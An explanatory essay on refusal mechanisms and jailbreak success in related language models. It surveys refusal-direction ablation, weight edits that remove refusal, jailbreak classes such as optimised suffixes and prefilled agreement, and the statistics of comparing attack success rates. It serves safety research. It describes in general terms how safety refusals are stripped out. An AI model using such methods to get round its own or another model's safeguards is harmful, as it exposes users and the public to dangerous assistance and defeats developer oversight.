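# When two models of one family share a refusal mechanism but fall to different attacks

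## Refusal, attacks and the claim that one mechanism lies behind them

Chat language models usually refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that presents such a request in a way that gets the model to answer it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computation inside neural networks, look for the refusal mechanism, the internal process that turns a harmful request into a refusal. Models of one family (models that a developer releases under one name in several sizes or versions) can appear to share this mechanism and still differ in which jailbreaks work on them most often.

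Suppose a family has a small model and a large one, and a researcher tries two attacks, X and Y, on both, using the same set of harmful requests. The table gives invented figures for the share of requests that each model answers.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack X | 60% | 20% |
| Attack Y | 30% | 45% |

Attack X works better on the small model, and attack Y works better on the large one. The researcher then looks inside both models and reports the same refusal mechanism in each.

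A difference in overall refusal strength doesn't explain the swap. A stronger refusal in the large model should lower both attacks' success rates and a weaker one should raise both, but X does 40 points worse on the large model than on the small one, while Y does 15 points better. So if the two models do share a mechanism, the swap must come from a more specific feature of it, from something outside it, or from measurement error.

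### How a model comes to refuse

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on instructions with good answers, and often on pairs of answers where one is better than the other. In some of these examples, the request is harmful and the right answer is a refusal.

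In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained base models of one billion parameters in two steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. This step introduced refusals through publicly available safety datasets. The second step trained the models on preferences between answers. Existing studies have not settled whether base models already contain the internal structure behind refusal before this training.

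### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

Jailbreaks come in a few broad classes. In role-play and similar attacks, a person writes a scenario that makes the harmful request look like part of a story or game. In optimised-suffix attacks, a computer search finds a string, usually gibberish, and appends it to the request. An attacker can also start the model's answer with a few words of agreement and let the model continue.

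Papers classify attacks differently. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) separates human-written attacks from attacks that an algorithm optimises. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) separates attacks built token by token from attacks built at the level of meaning, and puts human-written prompts in the same group as prompts that a second language model writes and refines. The classes also overlap in how they work. As *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) explains, the usual suffix search looks for strings that make the model more likely to open with an agreeing phrase, which an attacker supplies directly when beginning the answer for the model. So even if X is a role-play prompt and Y a suffix, they may exploit the same weakness.

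The percentages in the table are attack success rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a rate is produced. Researchers apply a transformation (the attack) to each prompt in a harmful set, collect the model's responses and give them to a judge, which may be a person, a list of telltale phrases or another model. The judge marks each response as a success or a failure, and the success rate is the fraction of successes. A rate of 60% therefore means that the attack succeeded on 60% of these requests, under these settings, according to this judge. The rate can change a good deal with a different judge. For example, a list of phrases will count a rambling non-answer as a success merely because it contains no apology.

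The most effective attack on a model is then the one with the highest measured success rate among those people have tried, and that rate depends partly on how much effort they put into the attack.

A success rate also does not show which requests the model answered. Two models that each answer 60 requests out of 100 might have as few as 20 of them in common. To keep this information, Chang and colleagues use a "vulnerability profile". They gave each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts to every model, took 20 responses per prompt, and recorded the share of coherent responses that were not refusals. A model that refuses 3 times out of 20 on a prompt has a vulnerability of 0.85 for that prompt, and its profile is the list of these numbers across all prompts. Here "vulnerable" means only "did not refuse", which is a weaker condition than giving useful help with something harmful.

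### Finding a refusal direction

When the researcher in the example reports a mechanism, the evidence will most likely be a direction in the model's activations. The method for finding this direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), and following it requires only school geometry.

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token position in the text. The vector starts as a representation of the token. Each layer in a stack then computes something and adds the result to the vector. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position is an activation, written h here. After the last layer, the activation at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

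Chat models also surround the user's words with marker tokens that show where the instruction ends and where the answer should begin. An activation can reflect only the tokens up to its own position, so the first activations that can reflect the entire request are those at the instruction's last token and at the markers after it. Arditi and colleagues examine the activations at these markers.

They run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For one layer and one position, let μ be the average activation over the harmful instructions and ν the average over the harmless ones. The difference of means is

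r = μ − ν

and dividing it by its own length gives a vector of length one that points the same way:

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

This is the candidate refusal direction. For any activation h, r̂·h measures how far h lies along it. Chang and colleagues call this number the prompt's projection, and each prompt has one projection per model.

Two interventions follow. Removal, or ablation, subtracts from h its component along the direction:

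h′ = h − (r̂·h)r̂

Addition pushes h further along it:

h′ = h + αr̂

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a factor α in the formula to set the strength of the push. Arditi and colleagues add r itself, which is the same as setting α = ‖r‖.

A toy case with two numbers per activation illustrates the formulas. Suppose the harmful mean is (4, 2) and the harmless mean is (1, −2). Then r = (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation h = (5, 0) has a projection of 3 onto r̂. Removing it leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has a projection of zero, and the part of h at right angles to r̂ is unchanged. Adding r to the harmless mean gives (4, 2), the harmful mean, so addition makes a harmless prompt look like a harmful one, on average and at that one place.

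Removal has to happen at every layer and position, because any layer left alone could write the component back into the residual stream. Addition needs only the layer r came from, across all positions. One can also make the removal permanent by editing the weights so that no part of the network can write to the residual stream along r̂. Arditi and colleagues show that this edit is equivalent to removing the component while the model runs.

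There is one candidate for each combination of layer and position, so a model with 16 layers and 7 marker positions, such as those of Chang and colleagues, yields 112. The method tests the candidates on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. Three scores measure how much refusal remains on harmful instructions after removing the candidate, how much refusal appears on harmless instructions after adding it, and how much removing it otherwise disturbs the model's behaviour. The method discards candidates that fail to induce refusal, those whose removal disturbs the model too much, and those from the last fifth of the layers. From the rest, it picks the candidate whose removal leaves the least refusal.

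This selection method picks the candidate that works best in one model, and minor differences can change which layer and position it picks. Chang and colleagues applied it to two models that shared a base model and differed only in the order of their post-training examples. It chose layer 9 at the sixth position from the end in one, and layer 11 at the second position from the end in the other. In five of the twelve models they studied closely, no candidate passed all the filters, and they had to drop the filter on disturbance. A different layer or position in the small and large models of the example would therefore be weak evidence that their mechanisms differ.

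### Thirteen models, one at a time

Arditi and colleagues applied the method to 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse through fine-tuning on examples and others through preference training.

The removal test used 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which the unmodified models refused. Removing the direction sharply lowered refusal rates in every model and led to unsafe answers. The addition test used 100 harmless instructions, and adding the direction made the models start refusing those too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not help because yoga can be dangerous. The paper concludes that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Later accounts that involve several directions complicate this conclusion, but the two tests did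 show a causal effect on behaviour in every model, not just a correlation.

The intervention was also fairly specific. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points after the weight edit. Scores on a fourth test, of truthfulness, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

The search selected directions from different places in models of the same family. In Qwen 1.8B it chose layer 15 of 24, and in Qwen 7B layer 17 of 32, both at the last token. Between the two sizes of Yi, and between the two sizes of Gemma, the token position changed as well as the layer. The two Qwen models' activations also have different numbers of dimensions, so one cannot test whether their directions are equal without first building a mapping between the two activation spaces.

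Arditi and colleagues also compared the weight edit with ordinary jailbreaks on six of the models, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The success rates below are percentages. All columns are for tests with the system prompt, the developer's standing instruction placed before the user's first message, except the one labelled otherwise.

| Chat model | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt | Optimised suffix (general) | Human-written | Written and refined by a model | No attack |
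|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 | 16.8 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 | 13.0 | 0.6 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 | 48.4 | 28.4 | 58.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 | 46.0 | 31.5 | 51.5 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 54.5 | 8.5 |

The same method gives quite unequal results on closely related models. With the system prompt, removing the refusal direction succeeds on 22.6% of the requests for Llama-2 7B and only 4.4% for Llama-2 70B. Without the prompt, it succeeds on 79.9% and 62.9%. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the edit disables the model's own tendency to refuse but leaves intact its ability to follow instructions, and the Llama-2 system prompt explicitly instructs the model to avoid harmful content. The Qwen prompt is much shorter and has no such instruction,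 and including it makes little difference. If they are right, a Llama-2 model can refuse a request through a mechanism that does not depend on the refusal direction. The researcher in the invented example found one mechanism in each model and may have mistaken it for the only one.

The Qwen rows also contain a real case of the swap. The general-purpose suffix beats human-written jailbreaks on the 7B model, 48.4% to 28.4%, but loses to them on the 72B model, 36.6% to 42.2%. The second gap is weak evidence because it is under 6 points and comes without an interval. The swap also does not change which of the three prompt attacks shown does best, since jailbreaks that a second model writes and refines lead on both models. The best prompt attack of all on the 7B model was a suffix optimised afresh for each request, at 79.5%, but the paper has no figure for that attack on the 72B model, so which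 attack is most effective on each model remains an open question.

The paper showed separately, for each of thirteen models, that the model has its own direction whose removal suppresses refusal and whose addition induces it. Comparing these directions across models was outside its scope, and it did not test whether the direction from Qwen 7B would do the same job in Qwen 72B. It also did not test whether the models' directions account for the different success rates of suffixes and human-written prompts.

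Later work tested more models but left that gap open. Wang and colleagues used the same method on newer models, including Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, and found that a direction computed from English prompts also removes refusal in other languages. The "universal" in their title refers to languages within one model. A direction in Llama-3.1 that works for German and Thai may be a good reason to speak of one mechanism for many languages, but it is not evidence about whether Llama-3.1 shares that mechanism with another Llama model.

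### What the example asks

The researcher's report of "the same mechanism, different best attacks" in the small and the large model contains two claims and a suggestion, and each needs its own evidence.

The table describes one set of trials, and the difference in attacks may not hold beyond them. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a claim about which attack is better, or which system is safer, is about a wider population of requests and attempts. Such a claim holds only if the rates being compared estimate the same kind of quantity and the judge measures it properly. If X had ten attempts per request on the small model and one on the large, the swap might disappear under equal conditions. It might also disappear with a new sample, since success rates are noisy.

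Finding a refusal direction in each model by the same procedure does not show that the models share a mechanism. Any model that separates harmful from harmless requests will probably have different mean activations for the two, so the procedure would likely find a direction in both models anyway. To claim that the mechanism is shared, a researcher has to define "same" for two networks with different activations and then intervene across the models, for instance by applying one model's direction in the other.

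Nothing said so far settles whether the shared mechanism explains the difference between the models, even if the swap is solid and the mechanism is shared in the fullest sense. It would help to measure the projection onto the direction for particular prompts. Suppose that attack X lowers the projection on the small model, so that its harmful requests look harmless, but leaves the projection high on the large one. Then the shared mechanism is at least a candidate explanation for X's rates of 60% and 20%, which can be tested by altering the projections and seeing whether the rates change. If X instead lowers the projection equally in both models and the large one still refuses, perhaps because its system prompt forbids the content, as seems to happen with Llama-2, then something else explains the difference, although the finding about the mechanism is still true.

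## What two models of one family have in common

A family name such as Llama or Qwen identifies a model's developer, but not how two models with that name are related. They may have started from the same trained weights, come from separate training runs on the same data, or have little in common beyond the brand. Anyone who reports a shared refusal mechanism "within a family" therefore has to specify how the models are related.

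Publicly released models of one family can be related in at least five ways: they can be different training stages of one model, differ in size, differ in training data, derive one from the other, or share a brand. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) provides the best examples of the first three. It released its OLMo 2 1B model at successive stages of post-training, and its DataDecide collection contains small base models in several sizes, trained on 25 different datasets. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) describes Google's Gemma 2 9B as a distilled model, one that learned to match the outputs of a larger model. A developer can also prune a large model by removing parts of it and usually training the rest further. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how models that share a brand word their refusals, using several generations of GPT and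 Claude.

| Relation | Example | What the pair shares | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One base model, different post-training | OLMo 2 1B after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training | Architecture and all pretrained weights | Post-training method, data or length |
| One training recipe, new seed | Two DataDecide 1B runs on one dataset | Architecture, data and settings | Initial weights and data order, and so the final weights |
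| Different sizes, one recipe | DataDecide models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters | Data and general procedure | Size, length of training and the pretraining run itself |
| Small model distilled or pruned from a large one | Gemma 2 9B and its larger teacher | The teacher's outputs, or some of its weights if pruned | Size and possibly everything else |
| Shared brand | GPT-4o and GPT-5.3 | Developer and name | Possibly everything else |

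Real pairs often combine several of these. Li and colleagues treat Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen3 8B and 32B, as comparisons of size, but a developer may also change the data or the post-training between sizes.

Documentation of how two models are related can be wrong. The model card for OLMo 2 1B names a set of base weights, and Chang and colleagues repeated Ai2's post-training from them. Across 4,452 harmful prompts, the correlation between the resulting model's non-refusal rates and those of Ai2's model was 0.811, well below the 0.933 between two of their own post-training runs. After fine-tuning, the Euclidean distance between their model's weights and Ai2's was 4,955, compared with 42.6 between their own two runs. Ai2's model turned out to be one round of fine-tuning away from a different branch in the same repository, which explained the lower correlation. When Chang and colleagues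 started from that branch, the correlation with Ai2's model rose to 0.949.

So "the same base model" has to mean the same final weights. Chang and colleagues also cite Lu and others (2026), who studied branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of their tokens. The branches refused differently after identical post-training.

### A family with known parents

Clean comparisons within commercial families are rare because several things change at once from one model to the next. Chang and colleagues built a family in which they could vary the data, the pretraining run and the post-training separately.

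Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide's 25 "data recipes", each a body of text with its own filtering and mixing. For each recipe, Ai2 had trained three base models of one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, each with a different seed, which sets the random initial weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues made two post-trained versions of each of these 75 base models, changing only the order of the post-training examples. Each of the resulting 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, for about 9.6 million responses in all.

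The 150 models form 75 twin pairs, which share a base model and differ only in the post-training seed. Another 300 are same-recipe pairs, whose base models come from different training runs on the same data. The remaining 10,800 are cross-recipe pairs, which share the architecture and the post-training but not the data or the training run.

Chang and colleagues correlated the two vulnerability profiles in every pair and corrected for the noise in rates estimated from only 20 responses. A correlation of 1 means the two models' non-refusal rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt. The table gives the average correlations, with a separate column for the one recipe for which they also repeated a run from its original seed.

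| Pair | All 25 recipes | Main recipe only |
|---|---|---|
| Twin | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Runs repeated from one seed | – | 0.844 |
| Same-recipe | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Cross-recipe | 0.779 | – |

Agreement between two models on which prompts they fail on is 0.173 lower when they come from different pretraining runs, even if they share the same data and safety training. It falls by only another 0.032 when their data also differs. The order of the three kinds of pair by agreement is the same in all 25 recipes.

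Even 0.779 is a high correlation, but any two profiles will agree to some extent because most models refuse the bluntest requests and comply under the strongest jailbreak templates. Chang and colleagues could remove this common part for 1,212 prompts, each of which puts one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 templates. For each model, they estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both. The gap between twin and same-recipe pairs on these prompts grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The similarity that a pretraining run adds is therefore largely in which template works with which request.

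A profile is specific enough to identify the run behind it. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference and matched its twin to the closest reference profile, and they found the right run every time. A similar test for the data recipe, using models from runs that the references did not include, succeeded for 24 of 50. Chance would give 1 in 25, so the data recipe also affects the profile.

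The main weakness in this evidence is that the judge is another model. Two of the paper's authors labelled a sample by hand and confirmed only about half of the responses it had marked as non-refusals. Correcting for this lowers the average vulnerability from 52.8% to 27.8%. The difference between kinds of pair is more robust. On four models with human labels, twins correlated at 0.635 and same-recipe pairs at 0.479, without the noise correction. The gap also persisted when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data with other public datasets, although only on the main recipe.

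### Running the same seed again

Twins share a pretraining seed as well as a base model, so the seed might explain their agreement. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with the same seed.

The reruns started with exactly the original's weights, but runs of this kind diverge almost immediately. In a short test with three such runs, nearly all the weight arrays differed by a few parts in a million after one step, and the relative difference was about 2% after 100 steps. A likely cause is that graphics processors add numbers in an order that varies between runs, which changes the rounding, though the test did not isolate this cause. By the end of training, the distance between the first rerun's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the weights of two runs with different seeds.

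The models' behaviour also diverged. Models built on the original and the two reruns correlated at 0.844, less than a fifth of the way from the same-recipe figure to the twin figure. On harmless prompts, they agreed even less (0.819) than same-recipe pairs did (0.851). Chang and colleagues also trained two runs that each combined one released run's initial weights with another's data order. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no detectable difference.

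Post-training is much more repeatable. When Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models again from the same base models and seeds, but split the work differently across processors, the new models matched the old ones at 0.9999 after noise correction. Twins therefore seem to agree because they inherit the same finished weights, not just the same instructions for producing them. However, only one base model has reruns, so the small benefit of a shared seed could differ for other base models.

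### How often a model breaks and which prompts break it

The correlation between two profiles doesn't depend on their average levels. Suppose one model answers three prompts at rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, and another answers them at 30%, 60% and 90%. The profiles correlate perfectly, although the second model is weaker on every prompt. A third model with rates of 80%, 50% and 20% has the same average as the first but the opposite profile.

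The data recipe can affect how often a model breaks while hardly affecting which prompts break it. Chang and colleagues compared the average vulnerability of the 150 models and attributed 49% of the variance to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run within a recipe, and 19% to the post-training seed. A recipe that makes a model somewhat more likely to refuse across all prompts changes its average but mostly leaves the prompts in the same order of effectiveness. The pretraining run changes which prompts stand out. Why the recipe and the run have these different effects is an open question, since the study did not test the cause.

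The data's lead over the run is also less certain than the percentages suggest, because the 95% intervals overlap widely. The data's share could be anywhere from 12% to 70%, and the run's from 16% to 59%. Even a claim about average safety can be wrong if it rests on one model per dataset. When comparing two recipes using one model from each, the model from the safer recipe looks weaker in 23.4% of cases.

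### One base model, different ways to learn refusal

The twins' post-training differed only in the order of the examples. Real models built on one base usually differ more, so the figure of 0.984 may not hold for them.

Nguyen and colleagues post-trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B), each in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and preference training. On 420 prompts that included several classes of attack, the attack success rate for Llama was 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, 6.7% with the added reasoning and 1.2% after preference training. For Qwen, the rates were 7.4%, 4.3% and 3.8%.

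In all three families, the refusal directions also moved away from the base model's and from one another. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and preference training stayed closer to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues then used activation patching to find the components responsible. This method replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another and measures the effect on refusal. They compared attention heads, which move information between token positions, with MLP blocks, which process each position separately. In the Llama model with ordinary fine-tuning, the largest effect came from an attention head that suppressed refusal. With reasoning training, it came from an MLP block that promoted refusal, and with preference training, the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated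 under all three methods. The effect of a training method on the form of refusal thus depends on the base model.

This study is small, with one size per family and what appears to be one trained model per method. The preference training also used a different set of prompts from the other two methods, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the data. Chang and colleagues' work gives a rough idea of the noise. Two post-training seeds of OLMo 2 1B differed by 5.6 points in refusal rate on prompts from WildJailbreak, a public jailbreak collection. Nguyen and colleagues' Qwen models with and without reasoning differed by only 1.3 points on WildJailbreak, which is no evidence of a difference. The fall from 47.8% to 21.8% between Llama's ordinary fine-tuning and its preference training is too large to dismiss as noise.

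Related models can also keep the same form of refusal. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, followed OLMo 2 1B through its public checkpoints. The base model rarely refused, and removing its candidate refusal direction had almost no effect. From supervised fine-tuning onwards, removing the direction reduced refusals, and the directions at later stages stayed closely aligned with the final one. This result plausibly differs from that of Nguyen and colleagues because each later OLMo model continued from one that could already refuse, while each of their models learned refusal separately, starting from the base model. The comparison with the OLMo base model needs care because Labunets may have used the weights named on the model card, which are not the ones Ai2 fine-tuned.

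Labunets also offers an explanation of why refusal often comes down to one direction. Many safety datasets contain refusals that open in the same way, for example with "I". Let r be the first token of the refusal that the model should learn. The gradient of the training loss with respect to the last layer's activation is

g = −w_r + Σ_k p_k w_k

where w_k is the output vector of token k and p_k is the probability that the model currently gives it. Training moves against the gradient and so, in part, towards w_r. If every refusal opens with the same token, every harmful prompt receives a push towards the same vector.

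The stable rank measures how widely such pushes spread. It is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 when all the rows lie along one line and grows as they spread over more directions. Labunets proves that for the matrix of target first tokens, the stable rank is 1/f, where f is the share of refusals that start with the most common first token. If half the refusals start with the same token, the stable rank is 2.

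To test the idea, he fine-tuned the final OLMo model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with the refusals using between 1 and 16 different openings. He compared the models once each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the activations behind refusal spread over more directions, and removing a single direction reduced refusal less. Two models with the same base and similar refusal rates could therefore react differently to ablation only because their developers worded the training refusals differently. This is one author's work on one small model. It also tests ablation rather than jailbreak prompts, so it doesn't show that varied openings help against those prompts.

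### Does size change the form of refusal?

One researcher's web notes, *Refusal Structure Across Models*, report that removing the best single direction made Llama 3.1 8B comply with about 80% of harmful requests. The same method made Llama 3.2 1B comply with only about 21% and Llama 3.2 3B with 15%. The researcher concludes that the two smaller models spread refusal over several directions.

Size is a doubtful explanation. The large and small Llamas come from different releases, and small models from other families behaved like the large Llama: removing one direction reached about 96% on Qwen3 1.7B and 90% on a two-billion-parameter Gemma. Models with one billion parameters can evidently have a single effective direction too, since Chang and colleagues found that removing each model's own direction raised non-refusal on plainly harmful requests from under 30% to about 80% or more in all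 twelve of the 1B models they examined.

The Llama figures may also be low because the search missed a better direction. In the 8B model, the average compliance score depended heavily on which layer the direction came from. It was 0.795 for layer 9, 0.335 for layer 10 and 0.570 for layer 11. The notes are unreviewed and cover one model of each kind, so they are a reason to test each size separately, not evidence of a general effect of size.

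Chang and colleagues' results for smaller models also leave open how closely a small model's profile matches that of a large model trained on the same data. At 150 million and 300 million parameters, twins again agreed far more than same-recipe pairs did, but each comparison was between models of the same size.

### What one may assume

Suppose again that attack X works best on a family's small model and attack Y on its large one. Unless the developer pruned one from the other, the two models come from separate pretraining runs, so the closest evidence comes from same-recipe pairs, in which both models are the same size. Even in those pairs, the same attack template was most effective on both models only 27% of the time, compared with 67% for twins. If larger models behave the same way, a change of best attack between two sizes is ordinary and is not by itself evidence of an effect of size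 or a difference in the refusal mechanism.

Researchers can assume more about two models built on the same base. If their post-training differs only in its random seed, a prompt that breaks one will probably break the other at a similar rate. If the post-training method or safety data differs, the shared base still lets researchers compare the models' activations directly, as Nguyen and colleagues did, but the refusal rate and the components behind it may have changed. A shared brand alone doesn't justify any of these assumptions. In every case, researchers have to test both models to find out whether they share a refusal mechanism.

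## What it means for two models to have different most effective attacks

The most effective attack on a model is a maximum over the attacks tried. If A is the set of those attacks and s(a, m) is the measured success rate of attack a on model m, it is

a*(m) = argmax s(a, m), over all a in A

Two models have different most effective attacks when this maximum falls on a different attack for each model. Adding an attack to A or dropping one can change whether they differ.

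Success rates on a single model can vary widely between attacks. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them on ten models with the same requests, software and judge. On OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the average success rate was 29.5%, but six attacks never worked and one reached 94%. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same developer, the average was 9.1% and half of the attacks never worked, but one reached 82%. The best attack on GPT-5.1 never worked on GPT-OSS-120B. A researcher who left out the 82% attack would have named a different best attack on GPT-OSS-120B and thought the model much safer.

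The answer also depends on whether the researcher compares single attacks or classes of attacks. The best single attack on GPT-5.1 disguises the request so that the model has to reconstruct it. Attacks in that class average 26.0% on GPT-5.1, while attacks that put the request into a formal structure such as code average 65.2%.

When attacks are averaged by class, a change in which class is most effective can also depend on just two attacks. Fang and colleagues compare sampling attacks, which generate many candidate prompts and keep the best, with revising attacks, which change a prompt based on the model's answers. The revising attacks have the higher average success rate on GPT-4 (71.5% against 45.0%), and the sampling attacks have the higher rate on GPT-5.1 (50.9% against 26.8%). But the sampling class has only five attacks, and two of them are variants of one method, with rates of 94%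 and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three average about 23.5%, which is below the revising attacks' 26.8%.

### Close leaders change places by chance

Suppose attack X succeeds on 40% of 200 requests and attack Y on 45%. A rate p measured on n independent requests has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a measured rate is its typical distance from the rate over the wider population of such requests. Here it is about 3.5 points for each attack. The standard error of a difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, so Y's lead has a standard error of about 4.9 points, almost as large as the lead itself. The difference between Y's leads on two models has a standard error of about 7 points.

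Now suppose X's true rate is 40% and the other attack's is 45% on both models, so the models don't differ. X will still come out ahead on a given model about 16% of the time by luck. If the errors on the two models are independent, different attacks will lead on the two models in about 26% of such experiments.

Pairing reduces this risk. If the researcher uses the same 200 requests for both attacks, some will be easy for both and some hard for both, and these don't affect the lead. Only requests on which exactly one attack succeeds do. If b is the share on which only X succeeds and c the share on which only Y does, the standard error of the lead is

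√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Suppose both attacks succeed on 35% of the requests, X alone on 5% and Y alone on 10%. The rates are still 40% and 45%, but the standard error of the lead falls from 4.9 to 2.7 points, and the chance of a false swap between two identical models falls from 26% to about 6%. If the overlap is the same on both models, the standard error of the difference between their leads falls from 7 to about 3.8 points. It may fall further if the researcher also uses the same requests on both models, because a request that favours Y on one may favour it on the other.

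Testing more attacks makes the top-ranked attack less stable. If 91 attacks were all equally effective, two models would have the same top-ranked attack in only about one of 91 comparisons, and a larger sample wouldn't make a match more likely. The top-ranked attack's measured success rate will also tend to be too high, since it ranked first partly by chance.

### Level, pattern and order

Two models can differ in how often attacks succeed overall (level), in how much one attack outperforms another (pattern), or in which attack works better (order). In the invented figures below, models B, C and D each differ from model A in a different one of these ways.

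| Model | Attack X | Attack Y | Lead of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| B | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| C | 20% | 5.9% | 14.1 points |
| D | 20% | 45% | −25 points |

Model B is less vulnerable than model A by the same amount on both attacks, so the two models differ only in overall vulnerability. On model C, attack X's lead over the other attack is about half as large. Statisticians call such a change in the lead an interaction between attack and model. On model D, the other attack is more effective than X, which is a rank reversal.

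Whether A and C show an interaction depends on the scale of measurement. If an attack succeeds with probability p, its odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. On model A, the odds are 1 for X and 1/4 for Y. On model C, they are 1/4 and 1/16. X's odds are four times Y's on both models, so X has the same lead on both in log-odds, and the interaction seen in percentage points disappears. A and B show an interaction in log-odds but not in percentage points.

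Neither scale is right in every case. But percentages have little room to differ near 0% or 100%, so a model that refuses more will often show smaller gaps between attacks for that reason alone. A drop in X's lead from 30 points to 14 therefore does not by itself show that X has any special relation to model A.

A true rank reversal can't vanish when the scale changes, as long as the new scale keeps the order of the rates. Log-odds do, so if X is ahead on model A and behind on model D in rates, the same is true in log-odds. A reversal is therefore a stronger finding than an interaction, but it takes more evidence, because X's lead must be clearly above zero on one model and clearly below zero on the other.

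Researchers sometimes rely on a weaker comparison, where the lead is statistically significant on one model but not on the other. Suppose X leads by 10 points on the small model and by 9 on the large one, each with a standard error of 4.9. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors, or about 9.6 points, so only the lead on the small model is significant. But the two leads differ by just 1 point, with a standard error of about 7, which is no evidence that the models differ.

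In Arditi and colleagues' figures, the suffix beats human-written jailbreaks on Qwen 7B but trails them by 5.6 points on Qwen 72B, a change of 25.6 points. If each rate comes from 159 independent attempts, that change has a standard error of about 7.6, so the suffix's effectiveness relative to human-written jailbreaks very probably differs between the two models. It is less clear that the ranking reverses, because the 5.6-point deficit has a standard error of about 5.5, and the suffix may well be no worse than human-written jailbreaks on the 72B model.

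### How often related models change their best attack

Noise in the responses also makes two models' full vulnerability profiles look less alike than they are. The correlations that Chang and colleagues report include a correction for this, which Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected r = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b)

Here r is the measured correlation between models a and b, and each ρ is a reliability, the correlation expected between two separate measurements of the same model. If r is 0.48 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the square root of their product is 0.6, and dividing r by it gives a corrected correlation of 0.8.

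To estimate a model's reliability, Chang and colleagues split its 20 responses to each prompt into two sets of ten and correlated the two resulting profiles. Because profiles based on ten responses are noisier than those based on twenty, the researchers used the Spearman–Brown formula, ρ = 2h/(1 + h), to convert this correlation, h, into a reliability for all twenty. In one group of twelve models, the reliabilities lay between 0.935 and 0.953, and the measured correlation was 0.930 for twins and 0.767 for same-recipe pairs. Dividing these two correlations by a typical reliability of 0.945 to correct for noise gives about 0.984 and 0.812. Noise in the responses therefore accounts for most of the difference between the twins' measured correlation and 1, but very little of the gap between twins and same-recipe pairs.

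The correction accounts only for noise from sampling responses, so a judge that makes the same mistake on every response to a prompt looks perfectly reliable.

The top of the ranking is much less stable than these correlations might suggest. Chang and colleagues scored each of 91 jailbreak templates by its average vulnerability over the 5 to 24 prompts that use it. The best template was the same for both models in 67% of twin pairs (95% interval 55% to 79%) and 27% of same-recipe pairs (19% to 35%). A new order of post-training examples, together with noise in the responses, is enough to change the best template in about a third of twin pairs.

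The table gives the share of cases in which one template leads another on one model but trails it on the partner model. Larger leads reverse less often, though this is less true when the two models come from different pretraining runs.

| Lead on the first model | Twins | Same-recipe pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 points | 2.2% | 25.3% |
| More than 20 points | 0.05% | 8.9% |

When one attack leads another by 10 to 20 points on a single model, the lead would look convincing in most evaluations. It nearly always holds among twins, but it reverses in a quarter of cases when the second model comes from a new pretraining run on the same data. When the data also differs, the reversal rate is only slightly higher, at 26.6%.

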